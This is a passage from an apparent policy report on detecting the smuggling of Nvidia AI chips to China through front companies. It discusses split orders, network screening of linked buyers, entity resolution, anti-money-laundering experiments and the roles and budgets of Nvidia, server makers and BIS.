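Caro thinks the US government has a conflict of interest too. Its AI plans rely on Nvidia's chips, and it allowed H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the proceeds, and later H200 sales for 25%. The revenue share seems a weak reason to tolerate smuggling, since the government earns nothing from a smuggled chip. Reliance on Nvidia is a more plausible reason for officials to be lenient with the company. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar accusation at the December hearing, asking why the government had let Huang raise profits at the expense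 of national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

But sellers do sometimes give up large sales. The California company in the Georgia case didn't complete an order worth about $170 million, even though the buyer had already paid more than $20 million. Super Micro's compliance staff turned away Megaspeed, which was spending billions. Commercial pressure probably affects how hard a seller looks for problems more than what it does after finding one. Looking into the companies around a buyer costs extra and no rule clearly requires it, so it is easy to skip.

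### An order split among eight companies

Suppose a group in China wants 4,000 GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. Eight companies each order 500 of them, and each has a 10% chance that its seller will flag the order and refuse it. If the eight decisions are independent, the chance that all eight companies pass is:

**0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%**

So at least one company will probably fail. But each refusal loses the group only 500 GPUs, an eighth of the order, and the group has about a 96% chance of getting at least 3,000. With a single buyer, it would have had a 10% chance of getting nothing.

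A single order for all 4,000 GPUs would probably also attract closer scrutiny. At the $300,000 per eight-chip server assumed for Example Cloud, it would cost $150 million, more than the $120 million order that reportedly led Nvidia to inspect a site. Each of the eight smaller orders is worth about $19 million.

Suppose someone compares the eight files and finds that the companies share a director, an address and a lender. None of these facts would look strange in a single file, since unrelated honest companies often share one of the three. But eight new companies that share all three, and order the same chips in the same month, are very likely acting together.

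That doesn't prove they are smuggling. A property group might set up a separate company for each of its data centers, with the same director, head office and bank. An honest group could explain this in one phone call, and would probably have mentioned it already to get a discount on the combined order. But the reviewer now knows to treat the eight orders as one purchase, which needs about 5 megawatts of power and includes $150 million of equipment financed by one lender. The reviewer can ask who the lender is and where the power is.

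The link would be useful even if each seller still had only a 10% chance of catching its own buyer. Suppose that a refusal of any one of the companies leads the sellers to stop all eight orders:

| How the group orders 4,000 GPUs | Chance of getting all of them | Chance of getting none | Average number it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, with a 10% chance of refusal | 90% | 10% | 3,600 |
| Eight companies, reviewed separately | 43% | Almost zero | 3,600 |
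| Eight companies, where one refusal stops all eight | 43% | 57% | About 1,720 |

Splitting the order doesn't change the average, but it protects the group from losing everything. Linking the orders removes that protection and cuts the average by more than half.

These results depend on the eight decisions being independent, which is unlikely to be quite true. The same people probably prepared all eight files, so a business plan that convinces one compliance officer may convince the others. In the extreme case, the files are so alike that the sellers either accept all eight companies or refuse them all. All eight then pass 90% of the time, and stopping the rest after one refusal adds nothing, because the sellers would have refused them anyway. The reviewer would have to rely on the shared director, address and lender as evidence in their own right.

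To compare two companies, a server maker also needs the files on both. Eight companies make 28 possible pairs. If all eight order from one server maker, it can compare every pair. If four server makers get two orders each, they can compare only four pairs in total, and if each order goes to a different server maker, none of them can compare any. Even if one server maker has all eight files, the lender may not appear in any of them.

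The Megaspeed allegations also involve a shared source of money. Prosecutors say Shao both financed the servers and controlled the front companies, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026). If so, a seller that had asked each company who owned it and who was paying might have got the same name several times, but it would still have needed other evidence to connect Shao with Megaspeed.

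### Weak screening or a flaw in its design

A defender of the current system could object that the real problem in this example is the 10% detection rate. BIS already recommends checks on a buyer's history, owners, address and data center, and a seller that did them all properly should catch far more than one front company in ten. If it caught half, all eight companies would pass only 0.4% of the time, and the group would get 2,000 GPUs on average.

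According to *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. Switching on a few servers would have exposed the alleged dummy servers at Company-1, and a phone call to a landlord might have exposed Hao Global's Thai customer. Neither check requires the seller to examine anyone except the buyer and its data center.

Comparing buyers also wouldn't solve the problem of insider help. If Liaw and Chang subverted Super Micro's checks on Company-1, as prosecutors allege, they could have interfered with a comparison of customers too, though they would have had more to conceal.

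Others might blame the lack of a licence requirement for most sales to Singapore and Malaysia before November 2026. An official who receives applications from every server maker could notice that eight buyers share a director, but only by comparing the applications. Otherwise the official reviews one buyer at a time, much as a seller does. Officials can also miss warning signs about a single buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the two companies had empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned suppliers of the Chinese military.

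In this rough example, sellers who screen buyers individually, without linking their orders, would have to catch about 57% of front companies instead of 10% to reduce the group's average to 1,720 GPUs. That may be realistic for companies like Janford, the supposed property firm in Tampa, but it is much less so for an established company with a genuine business that agrees to place one order for someone else.

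Weak screening probably explains most of the cases that have reached court, but those cases are likely to overrepresent the clumsiest front companies. The alleged plan to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company would have been harder to catch. A seller could have checked that company's owners, accounts and address and found nothing wrong. Asking where it would install the servers might have stopped the sale, but would not have revealed that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

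## Screening the network behind an order

To discover that Megaspeed was behind an order from a Japanese company, a seller would have needed some record that connected the two, such as a payment or a shared delivery address. Network screening is an organised search for records of that kind. The screener examines linked buyers, owners, financiers, shippers and sites together instead of one company at a time. The work has six steps:

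1. Gather records about buyers and the people and companies around them.
2. Decide which records refer to the same person, company or place.
3. Draw a link between buyers that have one of these in common.
4. Score each group of linked buyers, giving more weight to unusual links and to orders the group couldn't plausibly use.
5. Send the groups with the highest scores to an investigator, who asks them for an explanation.
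6. Apply the investigator's decision to the whole group, including any company that joins it later.

The other steps would achieve little without the last one. In the earlier example of an order split among eight companies, linking them helped only because refusing one company also stopped the orders from the other seven.

The software for this has existed for years, but BIS seems to have been slow to adopt it. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, an older report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes BIS analysts working mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel rather than databases designed to trace links. In May 2026, Senator Jim Banks was still asking BIS about its plans to use commercial software and data, according to his office's *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*.

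### When two records describe one person

Deciding which records refer to the same person, company or place is known as entity resolution. Suppose that a few months after Example Cloud's order, another server maker gets an order from a new company in Kuala Lumpur. The two sellers have these details for the companies' directors:

| | File on Example Cloud | Other seller's file |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Chen Weiming | Tan Wei Ming |
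| Address | Unit 3, Level 12, 10 Jalan Contoh, Kuala Lumpur | 10-12-03 Jln. Contoh, K.L. |
| Phone | A Malaysian mobile number | A different Malaysian mobile number |

"Chen" and "Tan" are ordinary spellings of the same Chinese surname, Chen in Mandarin and Tan in the Hokkien that many Malaysian families speak. But turning one into the other takes three edits, so the similarity formula given earlier scores them as only 25% similar. The addresses also look different until software rewrites them in one format. "Jln." is short for *jalan*, or street, and "10-12-03" gives the building, floor and unit.

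The screener then has to judge how likely it is that two records with the same name and address, but different phone numbers, belong to one person. A common method is to start from the odds for two records picked at random, then multiply by a factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is the chance of seeing that evidence if the records belong to one person, divided by the chance of seeing it if they belong to two. The rates in this table are invented:

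| Evidence | Chance if one person | Chance if two people | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The names match | 95% | 0.1% | 950 |
| The addresses match | 60% | 0.2% | 300 |
| The phone numbers differ | 50% | Nearly 100% | 0.5 |

If the starting odds are 1 to 10,000, the result is:

**(1 ÷ 10,000) × 950 × 300 × 0.5 ≈ 14**

Odds of 14 to 1 are a probability of about 93%. A match on the name alone would have given only about 9%, because many people have that name. The calculation treats the three pieces of evidence as independent, which they may not be. Relatives often share both a surname and an address, for instance, so 93% is probably too high.

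If the screener misses a true match, two connected companies still appear unconnected. A wrong match can do more damage, because it gives an honest buyer someone else's history and may join two large, unrelated groups, so it makes sense for a person to review doubtful matches. A passport number or company registration number would remove most of the doubt, but BIS doesn't include either in its suggested customer questions.

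### Who holds the records

No organisation has all the records a screener would want, and the confidentiality and competition rules described earlier make it hard to pool them.

| Records | Who holds them | Link they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Company registers | Registries; for beneficial owners, mainly public authorities | Buyers with the same director, shareholder or registered address |
| Orders | Each server maker, distributor and reseller, for its own customers | One person or company behind orders to several sellers |
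| Serial numbers and repair claims | Nvidia and the server makers | A chip that one company bought and another now has |
| Export filings and customs records | US agencies, foreign customs services and, for some countries, data vendors | Buyers with the same forwarder or consignee; goods that leave again after delivery |
| Payments and loans | Banks and other lenders | A common source of money |
| Power and floor space | Data center operators and electricity suppliers | Several buyers relying on the same space; servers with nowhere to run |
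| Customers for computing time | Cloud companies | One user behind several cloud companies |

Sellers can buy some information about the network behind an order. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends commercial platforms that search corporate records for links to restricted companies, but warns that a platform with incomplete or outdated data may miss a buyer with a complicated ownership structure. Platforms also can't supply unpublished records, such as another seller's orders.

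The US government has good information on shipments from the United States because exporters file the details electronically before goods leave, and BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all use the filings. But when Gigabyte ships a server from Taiwan to Malaysia, there is no such filing because the server never leaves a US port. BIS would have to get the details from the company or a foreign customs service.

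Serial numbers identify individual chips. If Example Cloud bought a chip and a different company later sends it in for repair, the serial number shows that the chip has changed hands. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which would also help it find contradictions between companies' reports.

A lack of repair claims can also be informative. The same paper cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a company running 4,000 chips should need about 18 replacements a year, and a year without any would be very unusual. Example Cloud, with 512 chips, should need only two or three, and has about a 10% chance of needing none. Companies can also use their own spares, so a lack of claims is only a reason to ask questions, mainly of large buyers.

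Comparing customs records with a count of machines can turn up missing goods. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's servers and racks. Nvidia has since said it found substantially all of the rest, so the 50,000-GPU gap was a good reason to investigate but not proof of diversion.

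Customs records can also be incomplete. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that companies specialising in goods such as microchips had disappeared from Russian customs data, although tax data didn't suggest they had stopped trading. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) describes goods that were recorded as exports to Russia's neighbours and were supposed to cross Russia on the way, but that the neighbours never recorded as imports. A screener with only the exporter's records would have seen a normal sale to a neighbouring country.

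There are few enough large data centers to contact every one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 megawatts. It also reports that Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the company that owns them, but the buildings Epoch has identified house only 15% of those chips. Public information is therefore much better at showing who owns chips than where they are.

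Landlords can fill part of that gap. The Tom's Hardware article *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that US officials who inspected Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024 found servers still sealed in crates when they should have been running. Visitors also described a nearly empty office in Singapore and a small one in Malaysia with no engineering staff. The data center's operator would have noticed from the electricity meter that the tenant was idle, but would have had no particular reason to tell Nvidia or a server maker.

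Lists of cloud customers became more important in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the new data center control also covers a change of use after the export, so a customer list from the day of the sale isn't enough. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 10 million TPP from each of five cloud companies. Each company is under the limit of 12 million and has an accurate list with one Chinese customer on it. Only someone with all five lists could see that the developer has the equivalent of about 3,200 H200s. That may not break any rule if the data centers aren't linked, but an official would probably want to know about it.

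### A graph of five buyers

In network analysis, a graph is a set of points joined by lines. Here the points are buyers, and a line means that two of them share something unusual. Suppose there are 2,000 buyers of AI servers, and a screener has collected three facts about each of these five:

| Buyer | Director | Source of money | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Example Cloud) | Tan | A private lender in Singapore | Warehouse W |
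| B | Tan | A large bank | Warehouse W |
| C | Lee | The same private lender | Its own |
| D | Lee | The same large bank | Warehouse W |
| E | Rahman | The same large bank | Its own |

Almost everyone in this table shares something with someone else, so the screener needs to know how common each shared fact is. One way is to score it by:

**score = log₁₀ (all buyers ÷ buyers that share the fact)**

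Tan is a director of only two of the 2,000 buyers, so that link scores log₁₀(2,000/2), or 3. The private lender finances only two buyers, so it also scores 3. Twenty buyers use Warehouse W, which belongs to an ordinary freight company, so it scores 2. Lee works for a corporate services firm and is the local director of 200 buyers, so that link scores 1. The bank lends to 500 buyers and scores about 0.6.

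The screener adds up the scores for each pair:

| Pair | What they share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Tan, Warehouse W | 5.0 |
| A and C | Private lender | 3.0 |
| B and D | Warehouse W, bank | 2.6 |
| A and D | Warehouse W | 2.0 |
| C and D | Lee | 1.0 |
| B and E | Bank | 0.6 |
| D and E | Bank | 0.6 |

The other three pairs share nothing. If the screener draws a line between every pair that scores 3 or more, A is joined to B and to C, so the three form a group. A seller that compared only the files for B and C would have found no link, because those two share nothing and are connected only through A.

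The group could still be innocent, so the screener has to look at what it is buying. A has ordered 64 servers, B 96 and C 80. Suppose Example Cloud is better prepared this time, and all three buyers have shown their sellers a lease for 1 megawatt of data center space in Johor. At 10 kilowatts per server, each order fits within its lease. But when the investigator phones the building's operator, he learns that all three leases are for the same hall. The hall can run about 100 of the 240 servers, which leaves the other 140, worth $42 million, without a place to run.

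The investigator puts all three orders on hold and asks for an explanation. The operator may be about to open two more halls, and the buyers can show the contracts. If they can't, the sellers refuse all three orders. Suppose a new company borrows from the same private lender the following month. Because the lender now has three borrowers, the new company would score only 2.8 with each of the other two, just under the cut-off of 3. This is a flaw in the simple formula, since a lender that finances a third suspicious buyer should attract more attention. A better system would lower the cut-off for anyone who shares a lender, director or site with a company already on hold.

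Lowering the threshold for everybody would be a mistake, because at 2.5 buyer D joins the group merely for using a busy warehouse and a popular bank. If the screener gave every shared director the same weight, Lee alone would link 19,900 pairs of buyers and join 200 companies into one useless group. Nominee directors, forwarders and office towers all cause this problem, but Singapore publicly marks nominees, which makes it easier to handle there.

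A reporting threshold would also miss some groups unless BIS counted their members' purchases together. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require a screening report for any customer that buys more than a certain number of restricted chips within 12 months. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, A, B and C would each be below it, with 512, 768 and 640, though together they are buying 1,920.

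### How often an alarm is right

As with name searches, even a good screen mostly flags honest companies. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 buyers divert their chips. A check of each buyer on its own catches 30% of those 20 and flags 5% of the 1,980 honest buyers. It raises 6 correct alarms and 99 false ones:

**share of alarms that are right = 6 ÷ (6 + 99) ≈ 6%**

A network check that catches 80% and flags 2% of honest buyers raises 16 correct alarms and about 40 false ones:

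**16 ÷ (16 + 40) ≈ 29%**

| Check | Diverters caught | Diverters missed | Honest buyers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each buyer on its own | 6 | 14 | 99 | 6% |
| Linked buyers together | 16 | 4 | About 40 | 29% |

An investigator would have about half as many alarms to check and would find nearly three times as many diverters. The higher catch rate and the lower rate of false alarms contribute about equally, since with either one alone, 13% or 14% of the alarms would be correct.

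Even with the network check, about seven in ten alarms are for honest companies. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a phone call and a request for documents, but an alarm would be a poor basis for automatically refusing an order, let alone for putting the company on a public list.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how many buyers are diverting chips. If only 2 of the 2,000 buyers were, about 4% of the same network check's alarms would be correct. Among new cloud companies like Example Cloud, where an earlier example assumed one in twenty was a front, about 68% of alarms would be correct. A screener with limited staff should therefore start with the riskiest kinds of buyer.

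These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for chip buyers. They are also rates per company. If the 16 diverters belong to four groups, an investigator needs to open only four cases to find them all. False alarms can also cluster if several honest buyers have the same owner.

### Experiments on money laundering

Banks have a similar problem, because each sees only its own customers while launderers move money through many banks. The Bank for International Settlements' *Project Aurora* (2023) tested how much a wider view helps. The Bank, which serves central banks, is unrelated to the US export agency that shares its initials.

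Real payment data is confidential, and nobody knows how much laundering it contains, so Aurora used artificial data in which the laundering was known. The data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts. Aurora added laundering schemes that moved money from a starting account through several layers of other accounts to a final one. Some schemes used "smurfing", splitting a sum into amounts too small to report, much as a group might split a chip order.

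The team tested five detection methods, each on data from a single institution, a whole country, and all six countries. Fixed rules like those many banks use found at most 25% of the launderers when each institution used only its own data. A graph neural network, a type of AI model that learns from the links between accounts, found about 80% when it used data from all six countries.

The jump from 25% to 80% overstates the benefit of seeing the network, because the team also switched from rules to machine learning. Even within a single institution, machine learning models found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did, which accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The effect of seeing more of the network is easier to isolate for false alarms. Most models trained on known cases raised about 40% fewer false alarms than the rules when institutions worked alone, and about 75%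 fewer with a national view.

Aurora also had much cleaner data than a chip screener would. Every record was complete and in the same format, so the team needed little entity resolution. No scheme lasted more than 14 days, while a front company may take months to register, order and receive its servers. The Bank for International Settlements concluded that real-world trials were essential.

*Project Hertha*, a later experiment by the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, showed a much smaller benefit. It simulated 1.8 million accounts and 308 million payments over a year, in one country modelled on the United Kingdom. About 1% of the accounts were illicit, the same share as 20 buyers in 2,000. Banks that knew their own customers well but not the wider network found 44% of the illicit accounts. The operator of the payment system, which could see the whole network but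 knew little about each customer, found 39%. When the banks also used the operator's warnings, they found 49%.

That is an improvement of 12% over the banks alone. The improvement rose to 26% for types of scheme that the models hadn't seen before, and the wider view helped most with complicated schemes spread across many banks. For chips, this suggests network screening would add to a careful check of each buyer but couldn't replace it. A seller that skips the call to the landlord because a system gave the buyer a low risk score could end up worse off.

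Hertha also had false-alarm rates close to those in the invented example. When the payment operator flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of its alarms were wrong. When it flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% were wrong, but it missed most of the crime.

The biggest obstacle to copying these systems for chips is the lack of confirmed cases. Hertha's models learned from simulated schemes in which the team had labelled the illicit accounts. Without those labels, the operator's detection rate dropped from 39% to 6%, because the models could only look for anything unusual. Hertha's data contained 2,000 schemes, while Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diverters has twelve entries, several known only from press interviews. For now, people would have to choose the weights in a chip screen by hand, as in the five-buyer graph, and adjust them as investigators report back.

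On the other hand, screening chip buyers is a much smaller task. A few investigators could read every file on 56 flagged buyers, which nobody could do with 308 million payments. Hertha left out business accounts, ownership records and sanctions lists. Ownership and finance would be the main evidence in a chip case, so neither Hertha's 12% nor Aurora's 80% is a good forecast of how well a chip screen would work.

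### Warnings about goods for Russia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used some network information to keep electronics and other goods from Russia's arms industry. In March 2024 it began sending companies "supplier list" letters, according to its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024). These letters name foreign companies that, according to commercial trade data, have been diverting high-priority goods to Russia. Unlike a red flag letter, which concerns a customer the seller already has, a supplier list can warn a seller about companies it has never dealt with.

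One of these lists had 684 companies, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Nearly 400 had addresses in mainland China, more than 200 in Hong Kong and 50 in Turkey. Some appeared several times under different addresses, so a recipient had to match up the duplicates itself to work out how many separate companies were listed.

BIS also makes "Project Guardian" requests, asking a company to watch for a certain buyer or for inquiries about a certain product. If one turns up, the company should refuse the order, or at least suspend it, and call the nearest BIS enforcement office. A request about a product could work for chips even if BIS doesn't know the buyer's name. For example, BIS could ask server makers to report any new company that wants 500 B300s. BIS promises that cooperation will count in a company's favour in any later enforcement case, even an unrelated one.

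The second search tool BIS recommends for these high-priority goods is the Trade Integrity Project, a public website run by the British-based Open-Source Centre that covers 50 types of goods. In August 2024 BIS added more than 100 parties to the Entity List, including suppliers named in its letters and at least four companies from a list kept by the project, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Over 100 to Entity List* (2024). Some sellers therefore had a warning before the official listing. BIS gave server makers no comparable public warning about Megaspeed.

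This method would be harder to use for AI chips. The Russian lists rely on trade records that show a named company sending an identifiable type of good to Russia. In the New Jersey case, the export papers allegedly described Nvidia chips as adapters, and customs codes generally don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones. BIS could use its own investigations instead, but then it would have to decide how much of its evidence to disclose. There is also no published measure of whether the letters reduced shipments to Russia, and other companies may have replaced some of those listed.

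In June 2024 BIS added addresses to the Entity List. JD Supra's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2024) calls this unprecedented and says the eight addresses, all in Hong Kong, had links to large shipments of sensitive goods to Russia. Wiggin and Dana's *Russia Diversion Risk* (2024) describes this as a new requirement for exporters to screen Hong Kong addresses. The companies at an address can change, so screening by address lets a seller catch even a newly formed company if it moves into a listed address.

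Address screening should carry over to chips quite easily, because the check doesn't depend on the product. It works best when one group repeatedly uses the same small office, since a match with a busy office tower means little. But a group can quickly rent another office once it knows BIS has listed the old one.

In June 2022 BIS and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, also warned banks, in a joint alert, about attempts to evade the Russia controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Efforts to Evade Russia Export Controls Highlighted in New Report* says the alert gave banks, credit card operators and currency dealers nearly two dozen red flags and a list of goods to watch for. FinCEN's alerts that March had focused instead on the property and luxury goods of wealthy Russians, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Red Flags in Real Cases*.

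A similar alert for chips would bring in evidence that sellers lacked in the Houston and Los Angeles cases. Hao Global's bank could have spotted the matching transfers by itself. ALX's bank would also have needed the shipping papers, which a bank usually sees only if it helps finance the trade.

The alert would also produce many false alarms, because an honest reseller often collects a customer's deposit and passes it straight to the server maker. To tell an honest reseller from a dishonest one, a bank would need to know whether the reseller had named someone other than the depositor as the end user. The seller's file would show this, so the file and the bank's records are much more useful together than separately.

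### Studies of the chip trade

Researchers have already traced some chip networks using public and commercial records. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a C4ADS fact sheet, starts with the final buyers and works backwards. C4ADS read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had acquired at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million. The contracts often listed the chips among many other products from several vendors. In one contract, a state research institute bought four A100s from a company that wasn't an authorised Nvidia distributor. C4ADS used WireScreen, one of the commercial platforms that Avellar and Grunewald mention, to identify that company's parent as Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology group.

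The contracts identify the last seller and the end user, the two parties an American exporter knows least about, but they don't show how the chips got to China. Researchers need trade records for that. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used such records to trace six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. One trail led from Etron, a Vietnamese company, to Suzhou Etron Technologies. A seller that compared the two names would at least have had a reason to ask whether the companies belonged to the same group.

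A September 2026 study by C4ADS combined several kinds of record. It documented 50 shipments and mapped the ownership of Megaspeed, which had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It found a network of beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Investigators had stronger evidence by then from Megaspeed's contracts and from text messages. A seller with only the ownership map might reasonably have kept asking questions without refusing to sell.

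These studies show that an outsider can find links from records that were mostly available at the time, but they are less informative about how much a screen would catch. The 50 shipments and the university purchases total about $15 million, while Company-1 in the Super Micro case bought more than 150 times as much. The large sales left fewer traces in open records because the paperwork named a Southeast Asian company as the end user. The studies also began with suspicious shipments or buyers and followed their links, but did not run the same search on a sample of honest traders, so they provide no estimate of the false-alarm rate.

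### Which links are costly to replace

Any group that knows sellers are comparing customers will try to reduce what its companies have in common. A new company, website or phone number costs little, and a corporate services firm can supply another director. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* describes how Sugon, a Chinese computer maker that the United States had restricted, set up another company, Nettrix, to acquire Nvidia chips. A screen that relies mainly on names and addresses will therefore quickly become less useful.

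Money is harder to replace. Few lenders will give $20 million to a company with no history, so the same financier is likely to be funding several buyers. The group could borrow from more lenders, but each would have to accept the risk, and each would be another witness if the scheme failed. Sellers therefore have good reason to ask where a buyer's money comes from.

Data center space is also costly, though perhaps not enough to deter smugglers. At an assumed $150 per kilowatt a month, renting 640 kilowatts for a year would cost Example Cloud about $1.2 million, or 6% of the value of its order. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the normal price, a markup that would easily cover the rent. The space is still useful evidence because the operator can tell how much power a tenant uses, and one that pays for 640 kilowatts but uses almost none will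 look strange within weeks.

Audited accounts, long-standing customers and a staff of engineers take years to acquire. A group can avoid the wait by persuading an established company to order for it, as Liaw allegedly tried to do with the Japanese company. That company would probably share no director, address or warehouse with Megaspeed, so the screener would have to find the connection by tracing the payment for the servers or where they went next.

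Keeping the exact weights and cut-offs secret and changing them from time to time would help stop a group from testing its companies against them. Investigators should also check a few low-scoring buyers chosen at random. Otherwise they will learn only about the kinds of diversion the screen already looks for, and will miss buyers that act alone. A real data center that resells a tenth of its servers may have no suspicious links to anyone until another company sends in one of its chips for repair.

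## Who should screen networks, and what it would cost

Screening networks requires an organization that can collect records, stop orders at several sellers at once, and answer to honest buyers when it makes a mistake. US law doesn't clearly give anyone this job for AI chips. The table compares four candidates. The last is a clearing house, a shared body that would collect and compare sellers' files.

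| Candidate | What it can see | What it can compel | Whom it answers to | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Serial numbers, repair claims, signed replies from chips, its direct sales | Contract terms, because it can withhold chips | Its board and shareholders | It profits from the sales it would have to stop |
| Server maker or reseller | Its own customers' files and payments | Documents and visits, as a condition of sale | Its owners and its chip supplier | A buyer it refuses can order from a competitor |
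| BIS | Licence applications, US export filings, intelligence reports | Records from companies under US jurisdiction; a halt to exports | The Commerce Secretary, Congress and the courts | Too few analysts, slow decisions, political pressure |
| Clearing house | Whatever its members send | Nothing, unless a law or contract gives it power | Its members or a regulator | Privacy law, competition law, and sellers that stay out |

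### Nvidia and its distant customers

Jensen Huang defends Nvidia mainly by arguing that it is too far removed from the companies that might leak its chips. If chips leak through a "customer's customer's customer", as he put it in testimony quoted by Oreskovic, Nvidia has no contract with that company and no right to read its bank statements.

But Nvidia can reach distant customers because they all need its chips. It now says that cloud providers outside the US that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies each chip's location and authenticity, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). Nvidia's location software was optional when the company announced it a year earlier. A supplier that can require software on the servers of a company it has never sold to could also require resellers to name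 their customers. Fleet Intelligence tracks more than 100,000 chips so far, which may be fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

Senators from both parties think Nvidia should have done more. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies like it can handle such technology "without perpetual oversight", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Dent noted that US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence by October. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked about Megaspeed's owners, Jensen Huang recalled "a Singaporean company with Singaporean ownership" and said Nvidia had not stopped selling to it because of ownership, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). His answer covered the company's nationality but not who was paying Megaspeed or who else was buying for it, which may be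 the kind of gap officials found.

Nvidia's best answer to the senators is that the government knew more and acted later. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats have asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether his department halted that inquiry or transferred it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. Both criticisms can be right, since Nvidia could have asked more questions and Commerce could have warned the company sooner.

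On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said its first chief compliance officer would report to Jensen Huang, its chief executive, and the board, instead of through a committee as earlier planned. Reporting to a chief executive is normal, but Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, so the officer might have to investigate a customer with personal ties to the boss. Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told Reuters that what matters is "which reporting line carries the authority to hire, fire and determine compensation". Nvidia hasn't said which one does. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expects the role to be "more ceremonial than substantive", which is hard to judge before anyone holds it. On 7 December the post was still empty, and Nvidia had hired a search firm to fill it (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia hires Russell Reynolds to find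 its first chief compliance officer*).

### How far a seller's responsibility extends

Nvidia's excuse applies less to server makers and resellers, because they know who placed the order and who paid, and they can make almost any document a condition of sale. But they don't have other sellers' files.

Other areas of law don't excuse a company just because it is distant from the wrongdoing. Carlson compares recent export penalties with those under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. That law covers bribes paid through third parties and, like export law, treats awareness that a violation is highly probable as knowledge of it. Companies responded by vetting their agents and distributors, including some they had no direct dealings with. The comparison is limited because a company chooses the agent who bribes for it and benefits from the bribe. A server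 maker has usually never heard of the broker three sales away, and gets the same price whether or not the broker is honest.

A fair duty would therefore depend on what each seller can find out. It could require a server maker to search its own files for shared directors, financiers and sites, and, when it refuses one order, to refuse every order linked to it. In Georgia, such a search would have caught the same man's second attempt. The rule shouldn't punish a seller for missing a link that appeared only in a competitor's files.

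### The staff and budget of BIS

BIS is the only candidate that can lawfully order many American sellers to hand over records. It can also act quickly. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* describes temporary denial orders, which remove a company's export privileges for up to 180 days to prevent an imminent violation. BIS can issue one before hearing from the company, and other businesses are then barred from taking part in exports involving that company. The EAR also let BIS extend these orders to related persons, including those connected through ownership, control or business dealings. BIS could therefore stop a whole group within days if it had already found the group and was willing to alert it.

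Finding groups takes staff, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, says the bureau's enforcement resources are "spread too thin". The figures below come from Kessler, from Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
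| BIS as a whole | $235 million | $450 million | $414.2 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million | Not in the committee's summary |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 | Not in the committee's summary |

Congress had not approved the increase by 9 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend stopgap funding to 19 March 2027, and stopgaps generally hold agencies near the previous year's level. Even if Congress approves the increase, BIS may not receive all of it. In 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had provided, about a tenth of BIS's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

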